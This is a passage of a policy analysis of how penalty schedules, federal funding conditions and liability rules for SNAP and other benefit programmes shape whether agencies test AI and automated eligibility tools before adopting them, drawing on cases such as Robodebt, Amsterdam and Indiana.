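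A state that introduced the tool without a control group would have seen better questions and happy staff, and credited the software. States buying SNAP tools now are likely to judge them the same way, by comparing error rates before and after. DWP's pilot and Amsterdam's internal tests also gave better results than live use. Testing models without their users can also mislead. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* grades language models on 459 SNAP questions, but the Los Angeles experiment shows that a chatbot's accuracy and its users' accuracy can differ by 20 points.

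### Errors and delays without AI

Officials make many mistakes without AI too, so a tool with a high error rate may still be an improvement. Magesh and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 40% in a federal scheme for injured workers. They report that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, but this appears to be the federal rate, which also counts faulty notices. Amsterdam's caseworkers were wrong about more than half the people they sent to investigators. In Britain, the share of wrong referrals with DWP's tool was about two thirds, but nobody can tell how much better that was than having no tool without a group of randomly chosen claims for comparison.

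Delay also harms people. As of 2017, injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died while waiting. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits that states paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. An agency that takes another year to test a good tool keeps people waiting for that year, and the harm to them is as real as the harm to people an untested tool would wrongly refuse.

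Small savings in staff time can shorten waits considerably. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models access to SNAP as a queue and treats AI as one possible way to shorten each call. In the simplest textbook model, if an office can handle 21 calls an hour and receives 20, callers spend an average of an hour waiting and talking. If software let staff work 10% faster, the average would fall to about 19 minutes.

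False positives have the opposite effect, because staff have to review them. At DWP's original estimate of 57 minutes a review, checking the 970 honest people flagged in the first example would take more than 900 hours. If such reviews took up 5% of phone staff's time, the office could handle slightly fewer than 20 calls an hour, and the queue would keep growing.

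## Which penalty, funding and liability rules go with cautious adoption

Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a disappointing pilot, but Australia's Department of Human Services continued with Robodebt despite a poor pilot, partly because stopping would have created a shortfall in the national budget. Governments influence whether agencies drop a system after a poor pilot through the penalties they set, the work they pay for and the legal claims they let people bring.

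### The American penalty before 2025

Congress rewrote the penalties for SNAP errors in 2002, and those rules still apply alongside the new cost shift. Under the *Food and Nutrition Act of 2008* (2019), a state becomes liable only if USDA is 95% sure that the state's payment error rate is above 105% of the national rate, and only if this happens two years running. The state then owes

benefits paid × (error rate − 6%) × 10%

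Pennsylvania paid $3.72 billion in SNAP benefits in fiscal 2023 with an error rate of 16.61%, so it owed $39.5 million. USDA can let a state spend up to half of what it owes on improving how it runs the program, and the state pays the other half only if it becomes liable again. Seven states owed a total of $102 million that year, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025).

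These terms suit an agency that wants to test before it buys. It gets at least a year's warning, can't be billed because of one unlucky sample, and can spend part of any penalty on the test. New Jersey's error rate jumped from 6.24% to 35.70% in fiscal 2023, but the state owed nothing because it was the first year above the limit. Two years later the rate was 6.86%, though the drop may have come more from fixing paperwork than from paying more accurately. Since 2022 USDA has counted a household's whole benefit as overpaid after certain procedural errors, even if the household was entitled to all of it, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*.

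The best objection to the 2002 rules is that they were too lenient. The $102 million was about 1% of the $10.5 billion that states paid wrongly in fiscal 2023. The limit also rises with the national average, so states don't pay a penalty if their error rates rise together. The national error rate went from 7.36% in 2019 to 11.54% in 2022, which raised the limit from 7.7% to 12.1%. In 2023, 28 states had error rates above 10%, and most of them were in no danger of a penalty. Once the temporary exemptions end, Pennsylvania would owe $558 million under the 2025 schedule for the same performance, 14 times as much as under the 2002 rules.

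Waiting for a second year seems to pick out the right states. Corinth finds that states' 2024 error rates explain 76% of the variation in their 2025 rates, so a state with a very high rate usually still has one a year later. Luck matters more for states with middling rates. Brookings finds that 43 states moved between payment bands at least once from 2022 to 2025.

### A smooth line instead of steps

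Because the 2025 schedule rises in steps, a small increase in a state's error rate can add a lot to what it owes. In fiscal 2023, the latest year with published sampling errors, Illinois paid $4.53 billion in benefits with an error rate of 9.91%. Under the 2025 schedule it would owe 10% of benefits, or $453 million. At 10.00% it would owe $679 million, although the extra errors would come to only about $4 million.

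A smooth schedule could charge a state 2.5% of its benefits for each percentage point of error above 6%, capped at 15% of benefits. Illinois would owe $443 million at an error rate of 9.91% and $453 million at 10.00%. No state would owe more than under the stepped schedule, so the federal government would collect less overall.

Steps also make large sums depend on technical details. The payment error rate is a state's payment errors divided by the benefits it paid. *How Fixing SNAP’s Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, estimates what would happen if USDA instead divided errors by the benefits households should have received. Error rates would rise by less than a percentage point on average, but 16 states would owe a different share. Nine would owe another 5% of benefits. The other seven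 would owe nothing in the first year, because their rates would pass 13.33% and qualify them for the delay. New York alone would save $1.15 billion.

A smooth line does much less to reduce the effect of sampling luck on a state's bill. The standard error of Illinois's rate was 1.00 percentage points. Brookings calculates that a new sample of cases would give the state a 50.8% chance of owing 10% and a 46.4% chance of owing 15%. Those two bills are $226 million apart, so each is $113 million from their midpoint. On the smooth line, a sample that is off by one standard error would also move the bill by $113 million. A gentler slope, a larger sample or an average over several years would reduce the swing. If the state owed $1 for every dollar of error above the 6% limit, Illinois would pay $177 million, and one standard error would move that by $45 million.

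Sampling luck also means that steps affect early purchases less than they appear to. At the start of the year, Illinois can't know whether its sample will fall above or below 10%. If its true error rate fell by a tenth of a point, it would save about $10 million on average under the steps and $11 million on the line, so its incentive to buy software is nearly the same under both. Nevada's standard error in 2023 was 1.09 points, about twice the half point assumed earlier in valuing its AI tool. With the larger figure, the errors the tool has found so far are worth about $3 million to the state instead of $6 million, but $3 million is still three times the tool's price.

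The steps matter more late in the year, when a state has reviewed most of its sample and can see how close it is to a threshold. By then it is too late for software or training to help, but reviewers can still look again at doubtful cases. Replacing the steps with a smooth line would therefore probably do more to discourage manipulation than to slow the purchase of untested tools. But British councils' subsidy depends on all the overpayments they record, so a threshold jump is a real incentive for them all year.

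### Charging for wrongful denials

The current error rate counts an underpayment of $100 as a $100 error. A wrongful denial could count in the same way, as an underpayment of the household's whole benefit:

error rate = (overpayments + underpayments + benefits wrongly withheld) ÷ benefits paid

The average household on SNAP in Illinois received $344 a month in fiscal 2023, or $4,128 a year. Nobody has measured how many eligible households the state wrongly refused, so the refusal numbers in this table are invented. The table also holds total benefits constant.

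| Case | Payment error rate | Entitled households without benefits | Bill under the 2025 schedule | Bill on the line, counting denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's 2023 payment errors | 9.91% | 10,000 | $453m | $546m |
| Slightly more payment errors | 10.01% | 10,000 | $679m | $557m |
| Fewer payment errors, more wrongful denials | 7.91% | 40,000 | $226m | $629m |

In the last row, the state has cut its payment errors by $91 million a year but has also wrongly withheld $124 million. The 2025 schedule would halve its bill. The line that counts denials would raise the bill by $83 million.

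The line also changes how much a state gains when its caseload shrinks. Between error rates of 6% and 12%, the state's bill equals $2.50 for every dollar of error minus 15 cents for every dollar of benefits. If Illinois correctly paid one more average household for a year, its bill would fall by about $619. Under the 2025 schedule, with a 10% share, it would rise by $413. States above 12% would still save money when people left, because their share would already be at its maximum.

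A schedule like this would also affect which software is worth buying. Rebecca Piazza of Code for America told StateScoop (*States are trying to reduce SNAP error rates*) that AI can spot blurry documents, read pay stubs and combine duplicate applications from the same person. Such tools can prevent both payment errors and wrongful denials, while a tool that only looks for overpayments can increase wrongful denials.

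No state has ever had to pay in this way for wrongful denials. The historical evidence for counting them is that they became more common in the late 1990s while payment errors fell. The main objection is that they are hard to measure. The official rate for mistakes in denials and terminations was 44.52% in 2023, but it includes faulty notices, so USDA couldn't just add it to the payment error rate. States' own reviews found a similar overall rate, 43.06%, but a few states missed many mistakes. Idaho reported a rate of 6.77%, which USDA's checks raised to 16.50%. No penalty depended on the result, and such gaps might grow if one did.

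Reviewers would also have to work out what each refused household should have received. Brookings, using a USDA estimate, says a full review of one case takes about nine hours and the whole system costs about $100 million a year. Even twice that would be small compared with the roughly $11 billion a year that states could owe. A review of denials would still miss people who gave up before they applied.

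### Bonuses that ended in 2018

From the 2002 law until 2018, the federal government also paid states bonuses for good results, which totaled $48 million in fiscal 2018, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. About half of the money each year was for accurate payments, and the rest was for low rates of mistaken denials, high participation and prompt decisions.

States responded to the bonuses and penalties partly by hiring consultants to lower the measured error rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* traces some of the falsification back to 2008. The national payment error rate was 3.66% in 2014 and 6.30% in 2017, the first year after USDA tightened its controls. USDA described the higher rate as more accurate. Nobody can therefore tell whether the bonuses and penalties improved real accuracy, or by how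 much.

Congress abolished the bonuses in December 2018. In the House debate, a member objected to paying states "for simply doing their jobs" (Congressional Record, 2018). The change applied to performance in fiscal 2018, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. That year had ended in September, so Congress withdrew a reward for work that states had already done, and states might reasonably trust future bonuses less.

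To address the manipulation, the same law required USDA to oversee the consultants' contracts, examine the review process in at least two states a year, and bar anyone who knowingly submits false data. These safeguards would matter just as much for a state that judges a new AI tool by its own error rate.

### Errors that carry no penalty

SNAP's 120-day hold-harmless period gave states little time for testing in 2025, because they spent most of it waiting for USDA's instructions. It also covers only mistakes in applying a new rule, so it doesn't protect a state from mistakes made by software it is testing.

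A better model is the extra six months that states can take before removing people from Medicaid under the work requirement, because the delay protects claimants as well as the agency. Its results are not yet known.

Another SNAP rule, which affects automation more directly, spares states penalties for errors caused by information they received from a federal agency and processed correctly. This encourages states to connect to federal databases, which is often sensible, but it also removes a financial reason to check whether the data suit the purpose. Robodebt's tax records were mostly accurate, and the harm came from what the department inferred from them. Excluding these errors only if the household had confirmed the information would keep most of the benefit, though it would add a step to every case.

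### The case for keeping the penalty

AEI and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, want Congress to start the 2025 cost shift on time. One argument is that errors persisted because they cost the states almost nothing. *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure*, from Debt Dispatch, a newsletter by Cato's Romina Boccia, points out that federal taxpayers have paid more than 90% of SNAP's costs while states make the decisions. States made $10.1 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025, including $8.8 billion in overpayments, and the error rate has been above 10% for four years. AEI's *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026) notes that the rate averaged 6.6% from 2017 to 2019.

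States bore just as little of the cost from 2017 to 2019, so weak incentives can't explain why errors rose afterwards. The pandemic and the stricter counting of procedural errors since 2022 probably explain more of the rise. But weak incentives may explain why states have been slow to bring the error rate back down.

Errors also hurt the families who receive too much. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (2026) explains that states have to claim overpayments back, often by cutting a family's later benefits, which can strain its budget or lead it to leave the programme. This is a strong point, and opponents of the cost shift accept it. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, also says that accurate payments spare families from having to repay. Agencies caused about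 57% of the errors in fiscal 2023, so many families are repaying money because of an agency's mistake. The 2025 penalty doesn't relieve them, because the state pays the federal government and still has to collect from the family. If the aim is to protect families, a more direct rule would make the state bear the cost of overpayments that its own staff or software caused.

Cato's other main objection is that delay rewards poor performance. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Gaming SNAP Error Rates to Avoid Federal Penalties*, give three examples involving the exemption for states with rates above about 13.33%:

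- Hawaii cut its rate from 20.94% to 6.68% in a year and so faced a bill of more than $30 million, which it would have avoided by not improving.
- A New Mexico official described a "balancing act" of bringing errors down, but not before the end of fiscal 2026. Falling below the limit could have cost the state $153 million.
- A whistleblower in Maryland alleged that two senior officials planned to leave correctable errors in place to avoid $240 million in penalties. Maryland's rate fell below the limit in fiscal 2025 anyway.

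These examples count heavily against the exemption but less against a delay for everyone. If all states started paying in fiscal 2030, as the farm bill deal proposes, New Mexico would gain nothing by keeping its error rate high in 2026. But Boccia and Turman (2026) estimate in *Don't Trade SNAP Accountability for Farm Subsidies* that the universal delay would cost federal taxpayers nearly $6 billion a year. Boccia also warns, in Debt Dispatch's *Delaying SNAP Accountability Is the First Step Toward Eliminating It*, that a first delay makes it easier for Congress to delay the penalty again or drop it. That could also make states less cautious, since a state that expects the penalty to disappear has little reason to spend money on careful testing.

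The best evidence that the penalty has done some good is that states have started to replace old systems. Mississippi is updating its 40-year-old eligibility software. Minnesota's legislature has set aside $90 million to replace a 35-year-old system in which workers type the same information several times. Kansas has proposed $4.4 million in upgrades, including a chatbot to help staff apply the rules, and Arkansas is investing in AI to reduce errors in its data. This fits the older theory that governments left alone modernise too slowly.

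The same list of responses includes Virginia's decision to stop accepting applicants' own statements about their eligibility, and Louisiana's cash bonuses for staff who find payment errors. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues in *To Mitigate Unfolding Hunger Crisis, Congress Must Delay the SNAP Cost Shift* (2026) that the rush has led some states to delay, refuse or end benefits for families entitled to them. It describes states asking for proof of income from panhandling and leaving applicants waiting for months in backlogs of extra paperwork. It also expects some states to consider leaving SNAP when their legislatures meet in January 2027.

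Neither side can yet show how the penalty has affected accuracy. The 2025 error rates cover the period to September 2025, mostly before states began their coordinated efforts, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Statement on SNAP Payment Error Rates Data*. The 2026 rates, due in June 2027, will be the first real evidence. They won't include wrongful denials, so even a large fall would not settle the whole dispute.

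The arguments from Cato and AEI support making states pay something for errors more than they support this schedule. Under the schedule, a state's bill rises by about $2.50 for each extra dollar of error, which is far more than the loss it is meant to prevent. States also had three months of fiscal 2025 left to respond when the law passed. Cato would prefer that states pay for all of SNAP, which would remove the thresholds and the effect of chance in sampling. But a state would then pay as much for a correct payment as for an incorrect one, so it would save money from anything that reduced the caseload.

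### Money that depends on testing

Medicaid is the largest example of conditional funding. To get and keep the 90% federal share for building an eligibility system and the 75% share for running it, a state needs federal approval and must provide evidence that the system works, including test results before launch and performance data afterwards. On a $10 million system, getting the ordinary 50% rate instead of 90% would cost the state $4 million, so skipping a test would save money only if the test were very expensive.

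The value of such conditions depends on the tests they require. Tennessee built its Medicaid system under this kind of funding, and a judge later found that the state had unlawfully ended people's cover. A system can pass checks for timely processing and correct data exchange and still assign people to the wrong household. A condition meant to encourage caution would require the state to measure the system's wrongful denials on the state's own past cases before launch.

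SNAP has no such incentive. The federal government now pays 25% of administrative costs whether a state tests a tool or buys it untested, so the state pays $750,000 of a $1 million trial. Raising the federal share for trials with a comparison group would cost little relative to the sums at stake. But states might relabel ordinary purchases as trials, as they relabelled errors when bonuses depended on error rates.

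Shared tools spread the cost of testing. USDA already gives states dashboards and data-mining tools for studying their errors. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay system checks applicants against federal databases, and Boccia and Turman credit it with helping agencies prevent, find or recover $11.7 billion in improper payments across government in fiscal 2025. They consider agencies' ability to ignore its warnings a weakness, but it protects claimants, because caseworkers need to be able to disregard a warning based on a record they know is out of date. A fault in a shared tool also affects every state that uses it, so sharing makes sense only if someone tests the tool first and publishes the result.

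The most direct evidence for a link with cautious adoption concerns paid pilots with a right to stop. Amsterdam decided in advance what its model had to achieve and ended the pilot when the model fell short. Indiana, by contrast, had agreed to pay IBM tens of millions of dollars in fees if the state took over the work of major subcontractors, which made stopping expensive. But a city that writes its own stopping rule is probably careful already, and Robodebt's pilot shows that a department can keep bad results to itself. A stopping rule would be stronger if someone outside the agency received the results and if the budget left out the expected savings until then.

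### Making someone pay for the harm

An agency that has to compensate people bears more of the harm and has more reason to test its software. In 2022, Michigan's highest court allowed people whom the state had wrongly accused of unemployment fraud to seek compensation, but the payments came about a decade after the agency ordered the system. The legislature also funded them separately, so they did not reduce the agency's own budget. Damages would probably influence a purchase more if the sum were fixed in advance, paid quickly and taken from the budget of the agency that chose the software. However, a benefits office in trouble would then have less money for caseworkers.

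Vendors could share the liability. Indiana's contract made IBM responsible for half of any federal penalties, but only after the full rollout, which never happened. A half share is unrealistic for the sums now at stake. Nevada paid about $1 million for its tool and could owe $50 million, so half would be 25 times the contract price. A vendor would refuse, charge much more or insist on a cap. A more workable contract might make the vendor pay a moderate penalty unless it had tested the product on the state's own cases and reported the results. Economic theory supports this kind of rule where liability has to be capped, but no benefits contract described here has used it.

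Governments could also refuse to collect any debt until a person has checked it. The check has to involve new evidence, because the manual step that Robodebt added in 2017 did not stop the false debts. But Michigan's claimants lost wages and tax refunds before anyone had looked at their cases, so even a modest check would have helped many of them.

The delay in repayment, which is the usual objection to checking, would put little money at risk if it lasted only a few weeks. In SNAP, the government recovers less than 20% of overpayments anyway, according to research that AEI cites. Staff time is the larger cost, and an overworked reviewer may approve whatever the computer suggests.

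### Rules about procedure

The Robodebt royal commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023).

This rule alone would not have stopped Robodebt. The 2015 proposal did include a statement about the law, namely that no legislation was needed. The companion recommendation, that legal advice go to Cabinet with the proposal, would have been harder to get around, because ministers would have seen the objection from the department's own lawyers. Outsiders still can't check whether officials comply, since the government declined to end the confidentiality of Cabinet documents, arguing that ministers need to speak frankly in private. It also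 agreed with the commissioner that new rules wouldn't be enough without a change in culture.

Under prior approval, a body outside the agency checks a tool before the agency uses it. USDA has required prior approval for AI in SNAP since February 2025, but a state can get it by promising to monitor accuracy later. Public registers rely on journalists, researchers and claimants to notice problems. Canada's register covers only a minority of federal organisations, and an entry that describes a tool without its error rate gives readers little to act on.

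The EU's AI Act combines several of these ideas. It classes AI that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, as high-risk. The supplier must test and document the system. The public body must assign competent staff to oversee it, assess its effects on people's rights before first use, register it in an EU database and tell claimants that it is in use. Claimants can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision.

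These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The transition rules could encourage early adoption, because a public body that already uses a system when the duties begin has until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. A benefits office could therefore avoid the duties for more than two years by starting to use a system before they begin. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. A European scheme like Robodebt could fall outside the Act, because the European Commission doesn't count software that only follows fixed rules as AI.

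### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the rules by how well the evidence supports them, starting with the strongest.

| Rule | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who doesn't gain from the result measures the errors | Audit of eight US states, and data problems in 42 of 53 agencies | Concerns error rates, not AI |
| Penalties wait for two years of statistically clear results | Published sampling errors for every state | No sign yet of whether states used the time to test |
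| Penalties count wrongful denials | Denials in error rose as payment errors fell, 1998 to 2001 | Nobody has tried charging for them |
| Pilots with a stopping rule and no booked savings | Amsterdam stopped, while Robodebt continued | Few cases, and careful agencies choose careful rules |
| Federal money depends on testing | Large sums at stake in Medicaid systems | Tennessee's system still failed claimants |
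| Damages and vendor liability | Cases in Indiana and Michigan | Payment came too late to affect the purchase |
| Hold-harmless periods | SNAP in 2025, where states lost most of the time | The Medicaid version has only just begun |
| Budget statements, approval and registers | Robodebt's documents show where a check was missing | No results from the new rules |
| EU AI Act duties | None yet | Not in force for benefit systems |

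Hardly any of this evidence measures effects on AI adoption. The first three rows come mostly from studies of payments and caseloads, so they show how agencies respond to penalties but not whether agencies would test software more carefully. Amsterdam's pilot is the clearest case where researchers can see both the rule and what the agency then did with an algorithm, but it covers only one city.

The Medicaid work requirement could soon provide a better comparison. About a dozen states plan to use the extra six months before removing anyone, while others will start in January 2027. If the states with more time measure their systems' errors first and refuse fewer eligible people, that would be good evidence for hold-harmless periods. But states chose whether to wait, so researchers would have to account for the possibility that the more careful states were the ones that waited.
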